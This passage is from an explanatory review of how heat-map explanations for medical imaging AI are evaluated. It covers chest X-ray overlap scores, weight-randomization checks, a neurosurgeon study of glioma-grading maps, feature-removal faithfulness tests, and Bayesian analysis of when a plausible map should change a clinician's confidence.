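Overlap (IoU) rose with the network's confidence for every finding. Across all findings, the rank correlation between confidence and IoU was 0.285, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order. The highest correlation, 0.734 for pneumothorax, was based on 11 examples. The team suggests that heat maps may be safer as a decision aid when the network is highly confident in a positive prediction.

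This is weaker support than it seems, because the IoU analysis included the network's errors and the team blanked any heat map whose predicted probability fell below a chosen level. A missed finding could therefore score zero whatever its map looked like. Part of the correlation may reflect only that networks detect findings more often when they are confident. When the team used hit rate and included only findings the network had detected, higher confidence correlated with better localization for four of the ten.

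### A fixed map that never looks at the patient

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had already tested eight heat-map methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around possible pneumonia. They treated each pixel of a map as a prediction of whether that pixel lay in the annotated area, then calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This score approaches 1 when a map colours the whole annotated area and nothing else.

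They also made a map that used no information about the patient. They averaged all the annotations from the training and validation images into one map of where the disease usually appears, then scored it on every test image.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
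| Network trained to localize the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map by adding the image regions that contribute most to the prediction, was the only method that beat the fixed average. Grad-CAM did not beat the average on either collection. Much of the overlap between a pneumonia heat map and a radiologist's box may therefore occur because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest.

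Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network when localization is the goal. Their scores support this recommendation, but such a network does not explain the classifier's predictions.

### What happens when the network forgets everything

Overlap measures how well a heat map matches the location of the patient's disease. Arun and colleagues tested whether the map depends on the network, using a method that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputes the heat map along the way, until nothing the network learned about pneumonia remains. Lago and colleagues explain that a map that stays the same is not sensitive to what the network learned, so it cannot faithfully reflect how the network makes its predictions.

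Arun's team measured the change in the maps with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. As a baseline, they scored 50 random pairs of maps from different X-rays. A method passed if the map from the randomised network was less similar to the original map than the maps in those pairs were to each other.

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both collections. XRAI failed on both, although it had the best overlap on both. A likely reason is that XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image, so their edges follow visible anatomy regardless of the model's weights. This would also help the maps match a radiologist's outlines.

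XRAI's maps still depended partly on what the network had learned, since they overlapped the annotations better with trained weights than with random ones on both collections. But on pneumonia, the maps from SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients fitted the radiologists' boxes better after the researchers randomized the network's weights, so choosing between the two networks by overlap would have favored the randomized one.

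Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that scattered colour over the X-ray in a pattern calculated from the model's weights would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern, but its map would not show which part of the image mattered.

Arun's team then trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of heat maps. On pneumothorax, similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to outline the disease. On pneumonia, XRAI reached 0.836, slightly higher than the 0.802 for two detection networks. Maps from two different types of network were usually less similar, with XRAI falling to 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia.

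Low agreement between two networks' heat maps is harder to interpret than a failed randomisation test, because the networks may reach similar accuracy by using different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. Low agreement still matters for a hospital that updates its software, since the highlighted areas may move even if the predictions stay as good as before.

### What overlap can and cannot establish

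Saporta's team explains that the cause of a low score is hard to identify. The network may be using the diseased area while the heat-map method highlights the wrong place, the method may be correctly showing that the network uses a shortcut, or both may be at fault. The team fears that a hospital will reject a sound network because of a bad heat map, and concludes that nobody should rely on heat maps to judge whether a network uses the right part of the image.

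The outline can also be too narrow. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest tube may lie outside the outline of a pneumothorax, and that signs of a portable X-ray, which suggest a hospitalised patient, lie outside the boxes for pneumonia. A network that uses these cues is taking a shortcut, but some other cues outside the outline are medically sound. A large pneumothorax can push the heart towards the other side of the chest, and a radiologist who outlines the trapped air will leave the heart out. Saporta's team adds that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly from the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall, and a method that highlights what is present may represent an absence badly.

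Lago and colleagues suggest tracking radiologists' eyes to learn which surrounding areas they consult, then scoring heat maps against those areas as well as the lesion. Maps would then not be penalised for highlighting some of the good evidence outside the lesion, but the larger reference area would also make it easier for a map to score well by chance.

A high score is just as inconclusive. The fixed average map overlaps with annotations without using any features of the patient, and a network can also score well by responding to a drain inside the outline or to traces of the scanner spread across the lungs. Yet high scores are usually read as evidence that the model uses valid features. *LMeRAN*, a 2025 paper on a chest X-ray model, measured the IoU between the model's attention maps and annotated lesions, asked medical experts to look at the maps, and took the results as further confirmation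 that the extracted features were valid and reliable.

Overlap is also of limited use to a clinician who wants to catch errors, because when a network reports a lesion that isn't there, there is no outline to compare with the heat map. A method can have a high average IoU on real lesions and still produce equally convincing patches for false alarms.

These measurements are still a reasonable way to compare how well different methods locate disease. *MedicalPatchNet*, a more recent chest X-ray model designed to be self-explaining, uses the outlines from Saporta's team to compare its maps with Grad-CAM's on hit rate and IoU. It becomes a problem when a developer presents the result as evidence of why the network made its prediction.

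### A framework that scores overlap and faithfulness separately

The 2025 framework from Lago and colleagues scores each property separately, which avoids that confusion. Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Developers can measure a heat map's plausibility by its IoU with the reference annotation. They can test fidelity, the framework's word for faithfulness, by randomising the model's weights. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps medical professionals do the task, which only a study with those professionals can show.

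They tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM scored higher than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. XRAI's results on chest X-rays show that these two scores can disagree, which is a good reason to report both.

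The order of the tests is more questionable. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before medical experts evaluate it. But the faithful heat map of their hypothetical flawed classifier would fail the plausibility test, so a developer who followed the order strictly might discard the method that had exposed the flaw. Testing fidelity before plausibility would reduce this risk. Under the framework, developers set and justify their own pass marks for each application.

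### Training a network to produce the expected map

A developer who wants a higher plausibility score can also change the network. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained DenseNets on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. During training, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each image with the disease, marked the strongest half of the map, and penalised the network for marked pixels outside the boxes:

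$$\text{total loss}=\text{classification loss}+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\text{marked pixels inside the boxes}}{\text{all marked pixels}}\right).$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. The number α sets how much the position of the colour counts relative to the correct label. Faruqui and Dubey tried four values of α from 0.25 to 1 and several versions of the calculation on seven findings, training 224 models in total.

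As α rose, median accuracy stayed fairly stable, but mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more between models. For pleural effusion, the example shown in detail, peak accuracy was about 1 per cent below that of a network trained only to classify. With a larger α, a greater share of the map's total colour was inside the boxes, but more boxes had no marked area.

One of their test measures is the fraction in the formula above, so the penalty is one minus the score. This score fell as α rose, even though a larger α trains the network more strongly to raise it. Faruqui and Dubey explain that a small α produces broader maps, which are more likely to overlap the boxes. That accounts for the boxes left unmarked, but it is less convincing for the score, because a broader map also puts more colour outside the boxes.

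The paper describes the improved maps as more faithful, but its measures only compare the maps with radiologists' boxes, so they assess plausibility rather than faithfulness. It includes no test that randomises the weights or removes the highlighted region to see whether the prediction changes.

If a network trained this way achieved a high score on new images, it might have learned to rely on diseased tissue, which is the purpose of the method. But it could also satisfy the penalty while still relying on a marker in the corner of the film. Each cell in the last layer of a deep network draws on a wide area of the X-ray, because every earlier layer combines information from neighbouring positions. The network can therefore carry information about the marker to a cell over the lung, and Grad-CAM will colour the lung even though the prediction relies on the marker.

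A network can also easily predict some boxes without detecting disease. Two of the seven findings, an enlarged heart and an enlarged aorta, always appear in about the same place. A network could learn to highlight that area in every patient while basing its answer on something else. For a finding whose boxes include a tube or drain, the penalty does not train the network to use the tissue rather than the device.

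Supporters of the approach can fairly reply that the penalty makes many shortcuts harder to use, even if it doesn't rule them out. The small loss of accuracy is consistent with this, since a network that stopped using a shortcut would do slightly worse on images where the shortcut works. It is equally consistent with the penalty having only interfered with the network's learning to classify. Swapping the laterality markers between patients, as DeGrave's team did for COVID-19, would help to separate these explanations. A test at another hospital would also help, since Faruqui and Dubey trained and tested on a single collection.

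Until someone runs such tests, physicians should be less reassured by a heat map that highlights the lung if the network was trained to highlight it. CheXNet was trained only on disease labels, so its heat map could highlight a marker in the corner of the X-ray and reveal that the network was relying on it. Training on the boxes penalises that heat map, whether or not the network stops using the marker.

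## What neurosurgeons accept as a plausible heat map

Overlap scores rest on the assumption that a radiologist's outline captures what a doctor would accept. A Canadian group asked doctors directly. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) showed 30 neurosurgeons a prototype that graded brain tumours and highlighted the regions behind each grade. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, then reported a reader study with 35 neurosurgeons. Both papers quote the same interviews, so the studies probably included many of the same doctors.

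### The grading task

The tumours were gliomas, which arise from the supporting cells of the brain. For each of 25 patients, the neurosurgeons had to decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (grade IV, the most aggressive) or a grade II or III glioma. The grade helps a surgeon decide whether to remove as much tumour as possible, take a biopsy or wait.

Each MRI scan came in four sequences, versions that show different properties of the tissue. One shows where an injected contrast dye has collected, and another, called FLAIR, shows swelling clearly. The software used SmoothGrad to produce a heat map for each sequence. The researchers chose SmoothGrad because it scored best of 16 methods on a test of faithfulness, in which they removed the most strongly highlighted parts of the scans first and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell.

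The neurosurgeons first graded a scan alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's grade, and again after seeing the heat map. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.12, and the averages for individual maps ranged from 3.13 to 7.27.

### What the doctors used the maps for

The five neurosurgeons who gave interviews had all used the maps to look for small lesions that are easy to miss. One explained that a large tumour holds the reader's attention while smaller satellite tumours go unnoticed, and that the maps showed these well. This is useful, but a box from a separate detector would do the same job, so the benefit doesn't depend on the map explaining anything.

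All five also found the maps most useful when they disagreed with the AI. One said they usually kept their own grade if the map marked features they had already weighed, because the disagreement was only over how to interpret the same evidence. If the map had little in common with those features, this doctor rejected the AI's grade with more confidence. The doctor often accepted the AI's grade when the map pointed to something they had overlooked. So a plausible map was not enough to change this doctor's grade unless it also showed new evidence that the doctor could confirm on the scan.

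The third use of the maps was to check whether to believe the AI at all. One neurosurgeon saw maps that highlighted the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain) more than the tumour, and would not have accepted those predictions even if they were correct. This doctor wanted predictions to be justified as well as correct. The bad maps lowered the doctor's trust in this model but raised their trust in AI generally, because they showed that a doctor could tell when a model relied on the wrong part of the image.

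Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the doctor wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 doctors said yes for fewer than 30 per cent of their scans. Doctors asked for maps more often when they disagreed with the AI. On a scan where only 6 of 31 doctors had chosen the same grade as the AI, 77 per cent asked for the map, compared with 17 per cent on a scan where all 29 had chosen the same grade. According to the reference diagnosis, the AI and all 29 doctors were wrong about that second scan. Jin and colleagues have raised a doubt about this diagnosis, but whether or not it is correct, a doctor who looks at maps only after a disagreement can't use them to catch an error that they share with the AI.

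### On the tumour, on the right sequence

Judging by their complaints in the interviews, the doctors considered a heat map plausible when the colour was on the tumour, preferably on the parts they use for grading. They objected to colour on the ventricles, between the frontal lobes and at the tips of the temporal lobes, where scans often contain artefacts.

The neurosurgeons also cared which MRI sequence the heat map highlighted. A tumour's edge may be bright on the contrast sequence and hard to see on another, so colour over the same spot means different things on different sequences. From the interviews, Jin and colleagues concluded that a map should give most weight to the sequence that most influenced the model's prediction, and should mark on each sequence the features visible there. The marked features need not include everything a doctor would look at, but they should not differ much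 from it.

The team turned these requirements into a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the map's colour on sequence m that lies inside the tumour outline, and $\varphi_m$ is how much that sequence contributes to the model's accuracy. Suppose $\varphi_m$ is 0.6 for the contrast sequence, 0.2 for FLAIR and zero for the other two. A map with 80 per cent of its colour inside the tumour on the contrast sequence and 20 per cent on FLAIR scores (0.48 + 0.04)/0.8, or 0.65. A map with the percentages swapped scores 0.35. A score that ignored the sequences would give both maps 0.5 if each map's colour were split equally between the contrast sequence and FLAIR.

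The neurosurgeons' average ratings of the maps had a correlation of 0.59 with MSFI and 0.57 with the simpler score. How well a map keeps its colour inside the tumour therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in average ratings, and taking the sequences into account adds little. Perhaps the doctors cared less about sequences when rating maps than when talking about them. Or they may have judged the maps by the sequences they would have used themselves, whereas MSFI takes its weights from the model.

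### Why strange marks bothered doctors more than missing ones

A map can fail by leaving out part of what a doctor considers important or by adding something the doctor would never have used. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) reports that the neurosurgeons preferred maps that left things out, because additions were confusing and took effort to interpret.

A glioblastoma often has a rim that brightens with contrast dye and a core of dead tissue. A surgeon can make sense of a heat map that colours only half of the rim, because they already know why the rim matters. If the map colours the whole rim but also a patch of healthy-looking brain on the other side, the surgeon has to explain the patch, and medical knowledge may not offer a reason. MSFI fits this preference for an incomplete map over one with stray colour, because it penalises colour outside the tumour but not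 uncoloured areas within it. The IoU used for chest X-rays penalises both.

Omissions still made heat maps hard to interpret. One neurosurgeon guessed that a red area marked dead tissue, then noticed a larger area of dead tissue in the temporal lobe that wasn't coloured. This ruled out the guess, and the neurosurgeon couldn't think of another explanation.

The evidence for the preference is thin. It comes from interviews and written comments, and nobody asked doctors to choose between matched maps, one with omissions and one with additions. Doctors also prefer the maps that are easier to read, and those may not be the most useful for judging the AI. Strange marks can be the most informative part of a map, as the colour on the laterality markers was for DeGrave and colleagues.

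The neurosurgeons accepted some marks outside the area they were considering. They were glad of marks on satellite tumours they had missed, and they could see these tumours when they looked at the scan again. They objected to marks that still made no sense after a second look.

### From region to diagnosis

A heat map gives the doctor a highlighted region and a predicted grade, with nothing in between. Jin and colleagues spell out the reasoning that a reader has to add. For a glioblastoma it might go like this:

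1. The map highlights the rim of the tumour.
2. The doctor looks at the rim and sees that it brightens with contrast dye.
3. The doctor knows that this kind of brightening is a sign of a high-grade tumour.
4. The AI's prediction of grade IV therefore makes sense.

The software supplies only the region and the grade. The doctor supplies the feature and its medical meaning, usually too quickly to notice doing so. When the patch is on healthy-looking tissue, the reasoning stops at the second step because the doctor sees no feature to name. It could also stop at the third step. A model might have found a real link between tumour grade and some change in the surrounding brain, but a doctor who had never heard of the link couldn't use it.

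A plausible heat map can lead a doctor to supply reasoning that the model may not have used. If the map highlights the rim of a glioblastoma, the model could have used the rim's brightness, its thickness, its irregular outline or its border with the dead core, and the map doesn't show which. Ghassemi and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. They argue that people fill it by assuming the model used the feature they would have used, which is a form of confirmation bias. If they are right, a misleading map is hardest to notice when it highlights a plausible region, because the doctor can easily explain why that region matters.

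In one interview that closely fits this account, the neurosurgeon admitted not knowing exactly what the model was doing, but was confident that it was using the same patterns of enhancement (brightening with dye) as a doctor would. A heat map cannot show whether the model uses those patterns.

Other doctors in the same study didn't supply the missing explanation themselves. One called the maps pretty but useless without text, and said that "a picture is never an explanation". Another could see where the colour was but had no idea why it was there. A plausible map therefore risks confirmation bias in some readers but doesn't automatically cause it, though five interviews are too few to establish how common the bias is.

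This is also why the doctors asked for a description of the marked feature in the terms a radiologist would use, such as the pattern of enhancement, the amount of swelling and any shift of the brain's midline. One suggested a checklist of yes-or-no findings that would add up to a probability of glioblastoma, and another wanted something like a flow chart. Jin and colleagues argue that naming the feature and explaining its meaning would leave less room for confirmation bias, because the reader would not have to guess.

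Asking for a description seems reasonable, because a doctor can check a statement such as "this rim enhances" against the scan and disagree with it. But a description, like a heat map, needs to be tested for whether it reflects what the model used. Software could satisfy the request by printing "contrast enhancement" beside every marked rim, even if the model never used enhancement to make its predictions.

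### Accuracy with and without the map

The reader study tested whether any of this affected the doctors' grades. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88.0 per cent). The last two columns below count individual decisions, 759 in all.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Doctor right when the AI was right (of 670) | Doctor right when the AI was wrong (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 82.5% | 576 | 50 |
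| With the AI's grade | 87.7% | 612 | 42 |
| With the grade and the heat map | 88.5% | 616 | 43 |

Seeing the AI's grade raised the doctors' accuracy significantly (p = 0.002), but adding the map made no significant difference (p = 0.35). Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement from the grade to the doctors moving towards the AI, since all 44 changes at that stage were switches to the AI's answer. Of those, 36 corrected an error and 8 introduced one.

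After seeing the map, the doctors changed 13 answers, 9 of them for the better. Decisions matching the AI's grade rose from 659 to 662. So the maps had no measurable persuasive effect on the doctors and did little to help them catch errors.

The final average of 88.5 per cent, about level with the AI's, slightly overstates the doctors' accuracy because it gives equal weight to six who dropped out early, three of them after only two scans. In the published table, the 29 doctors who graded all 25 scans averaged 82.2 per cent alone, 85.8 with the AI's grade and 86.3 with the map, so even with the map they were less accurate on average than the AI.

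The results for wrong predictions come from only three scans. On one, the scan with the doubtful label, all 29 doctors gave the same answer as the AI at every stage. On the other two, the doctors gave 50 correct answers out of 60 on their own, 42 after seeing the AI's wrong grade and 43 after seeing the map.

The study doesn't rule out that heat maps can change a neurosurgeon's mind. The doctors had already committed themselves twice before they saw the map, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reluctant to change again. That reluctance could also hide confirmation bias, which would be easier to detect if the map and the grade appeared together. Jin and colleagues attribute the maps' failure to help to the lack of descriptions. This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but it is untested because no group of doctors in the study saw maps with descriptions.

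Jin and colleagues cite similar findings from other specialties. In an experiment on diabetic eye disease, heat maps added no benefit beyond that of the AI's predictions, and in another study, pathologists made much the same complaints about unexplained highlights.

The maps also did little to raise average trust. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw its performance figures. After they had used it on the scans with the maps, the average was 6.6, though their ratings varied more. One interviewee said that a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would need no map, but that at 85 per cent they would want to see how it had reached its answer.

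### The same map, rated 1 and 10

Everyone who finished the study rated the same 25 maps. One neurosurgeon gave every map 10 out of 10, while another gave them an average of 1.04. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that more than half of the variance in the ratings comes from how generously each doctor rated, and about a seventh from differences between the maps. Jin and colleagues also found low agreement in the ratings they analysed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.528, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum.

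Doctors who liked AI rated the maps higher. Of the 27 who reported their attitude, 18 were interested in or excited by AI, and each of them gave the maps an average rating of at least 5.68. Six were sceptical or not interested, and none of them averaged above 5.25. The doctors reported their attitudes at the end of the survey, so seeing the maps may have put some of them off AI. But they had all seen the same maps, so even then something about the doctors must explain why only some were put off.

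Agreement with the prediction may also affect the ratings. The maps had an average rating of 5.1 on the five scans where most doctors had chosen a different grade from the AI before seeing its answer, against 6.4 on the other twenty. The maps may have been worse on difficult scans. Doctors may also rate a map more generously when they already accept the grade it is meant to support, and asking how well the map matches their "clinical judgment" may encourage this. Every doctor agreed with the AI on the scan with the doubtful label, and its map was the highest rated of the seven for scans that the data set labels grade II or III.

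The neurosurgeons did share some standards. They approved of colour on the tumour, and the interviewees who mentioned colour on the ventricles or other irrelevant tissue all counted it against the model. Beyond that, plausibility ratings depend heavily on who gives them, so ratings like those of the HybridCATNet heat maps are hard to interpret without knowing who the clinicians were and what they already thought of AI. The neurosurgeons' average of 6.12 may be somewhat high, since only 15 per cent of those invited took part and two thirds of those who reported an attitude were already keen on AI.

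## Testing whether plausible maps go with correct predictions

A neurosurgeon who rejects a tumour grade because the heat map highlights the ventricles assumes that odd maps tend to accompany wrong grades. Jin and colleagues tested that assumption in the 2022 paper that also describes the prototype for neurosurgeons. They use the term "informative plausibility" to mean that plausible explanations accompany correct predictions and implausible ones accompany errors.

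Informative plausibility is one of five requirements they set for explanations in clinical software. An explanation should also make sense to clinicians without technical training, suit the way they reason, appear quickly enough for the task, and be faithful to the model. They put faithfulness ahead of informative plausibility because a doctor who judges a prediction by its map assumes that the map reflects the model. If it doesn't, the doctor may reject a correct grade only because the heat-map method highlighted the wrong place.

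### Removing what the map highlights

The team ran 16 common heat-map methods on the glioma-grading task. They ran 12 of these on a second task, detecting a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee) on MRI. Ten of the 16 methods calculate the map from gradients, as Grad-CAM does. The other six alter the scan and record how the output changes, as occlusion does. For each task, the team trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The brain networks graded 89.5 per cent of test scans correctly on average, and the knee networks had an average AUC of 0.79.

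The main test of faithfulness was feature removal. The researcher overwrites the most strongly coloured parts of the scans with a constant value, runs the network again and records its performance, then continues down to the least coloured parts. If the colour lies on what the network relies on, performance collapses early, and the area under the curve of performance against tissue removed (AUPC) is small. Some methods colour far more of the scan than others, so the team repeated the removal with each map's values shuffled into random positions and took the difference:

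$$\Delta\mathrm{AUPC}=\mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{shuffled}}-\mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{map}}.$$

A score of 0 means that removing the highlighted tissue did no more damage than removing tissue at random. On one brain network, the best method had an area of 0.18, compared with 0.87 for its shuffled maps, so it scored about 0.7.

Averaged over the five brain networks, the top five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and Grad-CAM scored 0.22. SmoothGrad came fifth, although the reader study had used it because it came first in the same kind of test. On the knee task, every method scored between −0.05 and 0.00. A method's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on the other.

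The knee result counts against the maps, but feature removal can underrate a faithful map. If a tear is visible in two views and the map highlights only one, the network can still detect the tear in the other view after the researcher blanks the highlighted part. A scan full of blanks is also unlike anything in the training data, so performance may fall for that reason alone. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats features as independent and that researchers do not agree on what should replace the removed tissue.

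They therefore added a test in which they knew what the network used. They generated artificial brain tumours whose shape always matched the grade on the contrast sequence but matched it only 70 per cent of the time on FLAIR. They then gave the trained network tumours whose shapes indicated opposite grades on the two sequences, and its predictions matched the contrast sequence almost every time. A faithful map should put its colour on the tumour in that sequence. The best method, guided backpropagation, put an average of 49 per cent of its colour there. SmoothGrad put only 3 per cent there, even though it had been the best method at ranking the four MRI sequences by their importance to the real brain networks.

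A vendor could therefore describe SmoothGrad as one of the most or least faithful methods by choosing which test to report. Rankings on the artificial tumours did not correlate significantly with rankings on real patients. The two settings used different networks, so the lack of correlation doesn't prove that either test is wrong, but it means a developer has to test faithfulness on the model the hospital will use.

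### Comparing the maps of right and wrong predictions

The team used a score called MSFI to measure plausibility without asking doctors to rate thousands of maps. MSFI is the share of a map's colour inside the annotated area, weighted by the importance of each MRI sequence. For the knee annotations, Jin, who has a medical degree, drew boxes around the whole meniscus, so a map could score well by highlighting an intact part of a torn meniscus.

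On the brain scans, plausibility rose with the model's confidence, as it had on chest X-rays. The rank correlations ranged from 0.18 for Grad-CAM to 0.60 for occlusion. On the knee images, they were all slightly negative. But a doctor can read the model's confidence directly from the software. The doctor needs to know whether the prediction is right, and plausibility was a much worse indicator of correctness than of confidence.

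The table gives results for six of the methods on the brain scans. Feature ablation, like occlusion, blanks parts of the scan and measures the effect on the prediction. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map with finer gradient information, and DeepLift compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image.

| Method | Feature-removal score | Median plausibility, right predictions | Median plausibility, wrong predictions | Average time per map |
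|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 29 minutes |
| Feature ablation | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 82 seconds |
| DeepLift | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 5 seconds |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 3 seconds |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 14 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Under 1 second |

Guided Grad-CAM had one of the two best removal scores and very plausible maps, but its maps for wrong grades were almost as plausible as its maps for right ones. Occlusion maps best distinguished right grades from wrong ones, although the method's removal score was mediocre and each map took about half an hour to produce.

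In the brain task, six of the 16 methods produced significantly more plausible maps for correct predictions than for wrong ones. None did in the knee task. Part of the difference in the brain task came from tumour grade, because every method produced more plausible maps for high-grade tumours than for low-grade ones.

Suppose a model makes equal numbers of high-grade and low-grade predictions, and is right on 95 per cent of the high-grade ones but only 60 per cent of the low-grade ones. Its maps look plausible for 90 per cent of high-grade predictions and 40 per cent of low-grade ones, whether or not the prediction is right. Over all patients, 71 per cent of right predictions and 46 per cent of wrong ones have plausible maps. This difference doesn't help the doctor detect errors, because the doctor already knows which grade the model predicted, and the map adds no information about errors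 among predictions of the same grade.

When Jin and colleagues compared only predictions of the same grade, two methods' scores still differed between right and wrong high-grade predictions: occlusion (p = 0.003) and feature ablation (p = 0.01). Multiplying these p-values by 16, a standard correction for running 16 tests, gives about 0.05 and 0.16. Even for these two methods, the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not tell right predictions from wrong ones by eye.

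In the brain results, five similar networks graded the same 74 patients, and only about 39 of their 370 predictions were wrong. With so few errors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, especially once the team split the errors by grade. A few unusual patients could also have produced occlusion's advantage.

Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was suitable for clinical use, because none was reliably faithful across both tasks and none had informative plausibility. They set no threshold for faithfulness in advance, and several methods did far better than chance on the brain scans, so the conclusion partly reflects how much weight they gave to the knee results. The conclusion is fair for using maps to catch errors. It is less clearly fair for a surgeon who only wants help finding small satellite tumours, since a map can help with that even if it doesn't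 distinguish correct grades from incorrect ones.

### How much a plausible map should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a map should change a doctor's confidence. Let m be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right predictions that have plausible maps, and b the share of its wrong predictions that have plausible maps. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})=\frac{ma}{ma+(1-m)b},$$

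$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{implausible})=\frac{m(1-a)}{m(1-a)+(1-m)(1-b)}.$$

A hypothetical model is right in 80 of 100 cases. If 90 per cent of its right predictions and 70 per cent of its wrong ones have plausible maps, then 72 right and 14 wrong predictions have plausible maps. A prediction with a plausible map is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time (72 of 86). The remaining 14 predictions have implausible maps, and 8 of them, or about 57 per cent, are right.

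| Plausible maps among right predictions | Plausible maps among wrong predictions | Chance of being right after a plausible map | Chance of being right after an implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | No such maps |

A plausible map should raise confidence in a prediction only if right predictions get plausible maps more often than wrong ones do. Such a map multiplies the odds that the prediction is right by the ratio of those two rates, so if every map looks plausible, the odds don't change. With SmoothGrad on the brain scans, median plausibility was 0.39 for right and wrong predictions alike, so about half of each group had maps scoring above 0.39. Learning that a map scored above 0.39 should therefore have left a doctor's confidence in the prediction at about 89 per cent, the model's average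 accuracy.

An implausible map should usually change a clinician's confidence in a prediction more than a plausible one. Suppose 80 per cent of predictions are correct, and maps look plausible for 90 per cent of the correct predictions and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. A plausible map then raises the probability that a prediction is correct by 4 percentage points, and an implausible one lowers it by 23. The two resulting probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of map appears, must average 80 per cent, so when most maps look plausible, each plausible map can add only a little.

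Even so, a prediction with a 57 per cent chance of being right is more likely right than wrong, so a doctor who automatically switched to the opposite answer in a yes-or-no task would lose accuracy. An implausible map is a reason to look at the scan again, but whether to overrule the model depends on how accurate the doctor is without it.

### When doctor and model can beat either alone

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, revised May 2025) contains two theorems about complementary performance (clinician and AI together doing better than either alone). The theorems use a simple model in which the clinician either accepts the AI's answer or gives their own, which the AI's answer does not influence. The chance of accepting depends only on how plausible the explanation looks, and never falls as plausibility rises. The formulas also require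 the clinician's own answers to be equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong.

Let h be the clinician's accuracy alone, m the AI's and t the team's. Let $f_r$ and $f_w$ be the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that the clinician accepts. Then

$$t=m f_r+h\big[m(1-f_r)+(1-m)(1-f_w)\big].$$

The first term represents correct answers that the clinician accepts. The square brackets contain the share of answers the clinician rejects, and the clinician gets a fraction h of those right.

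Theorem 1 covers the case in which plausibility is independent of the AI's correctness. The clinician then accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate f, and the formula reduces to $t=fm+(1-f)h$. This is a weighted average of the AI's and the clinician's accuracies, so the team can't be more accurate than its better member. If the AI is better, the team does best when the clinician accepts every answer, which only matches the AI's accuracy.

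Theorem 2 gives the condition for beating both. When the AI is more accurate than the clinician, it is

$$f_r>\frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,f_w+\frac{m-h}{m(1-h)},$$

and when the clinician is at least as accurate as the AI, the last term drops out. Put more simply, the AI must be more accurate than the clinician on the answers the clinician accepts, and less accurate than the clinician on the answers the clinician rejects.

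An example connects the theorem to the Bayes table. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and plausible maps accompany 90 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. The clinician accepts every answer with a plausible map and decides the other cases alone. The team is more accurate than either member alone only if the clinician's own accuracy is between 57 and 84 per cent. A clinician who is right 70 per cent of the time accepts 86 answers, 72 of them right, and gets about 10 of the remaining 14 cases right, so the team scores 82. A clinician who is right half the time gets 7 of the 14, and the team scores 79. If plausible maps accompany only 30 per cent of wrong answers, the range becomes 36 to 92 per cent, and the team with the 70 per cent clinician scores 87.

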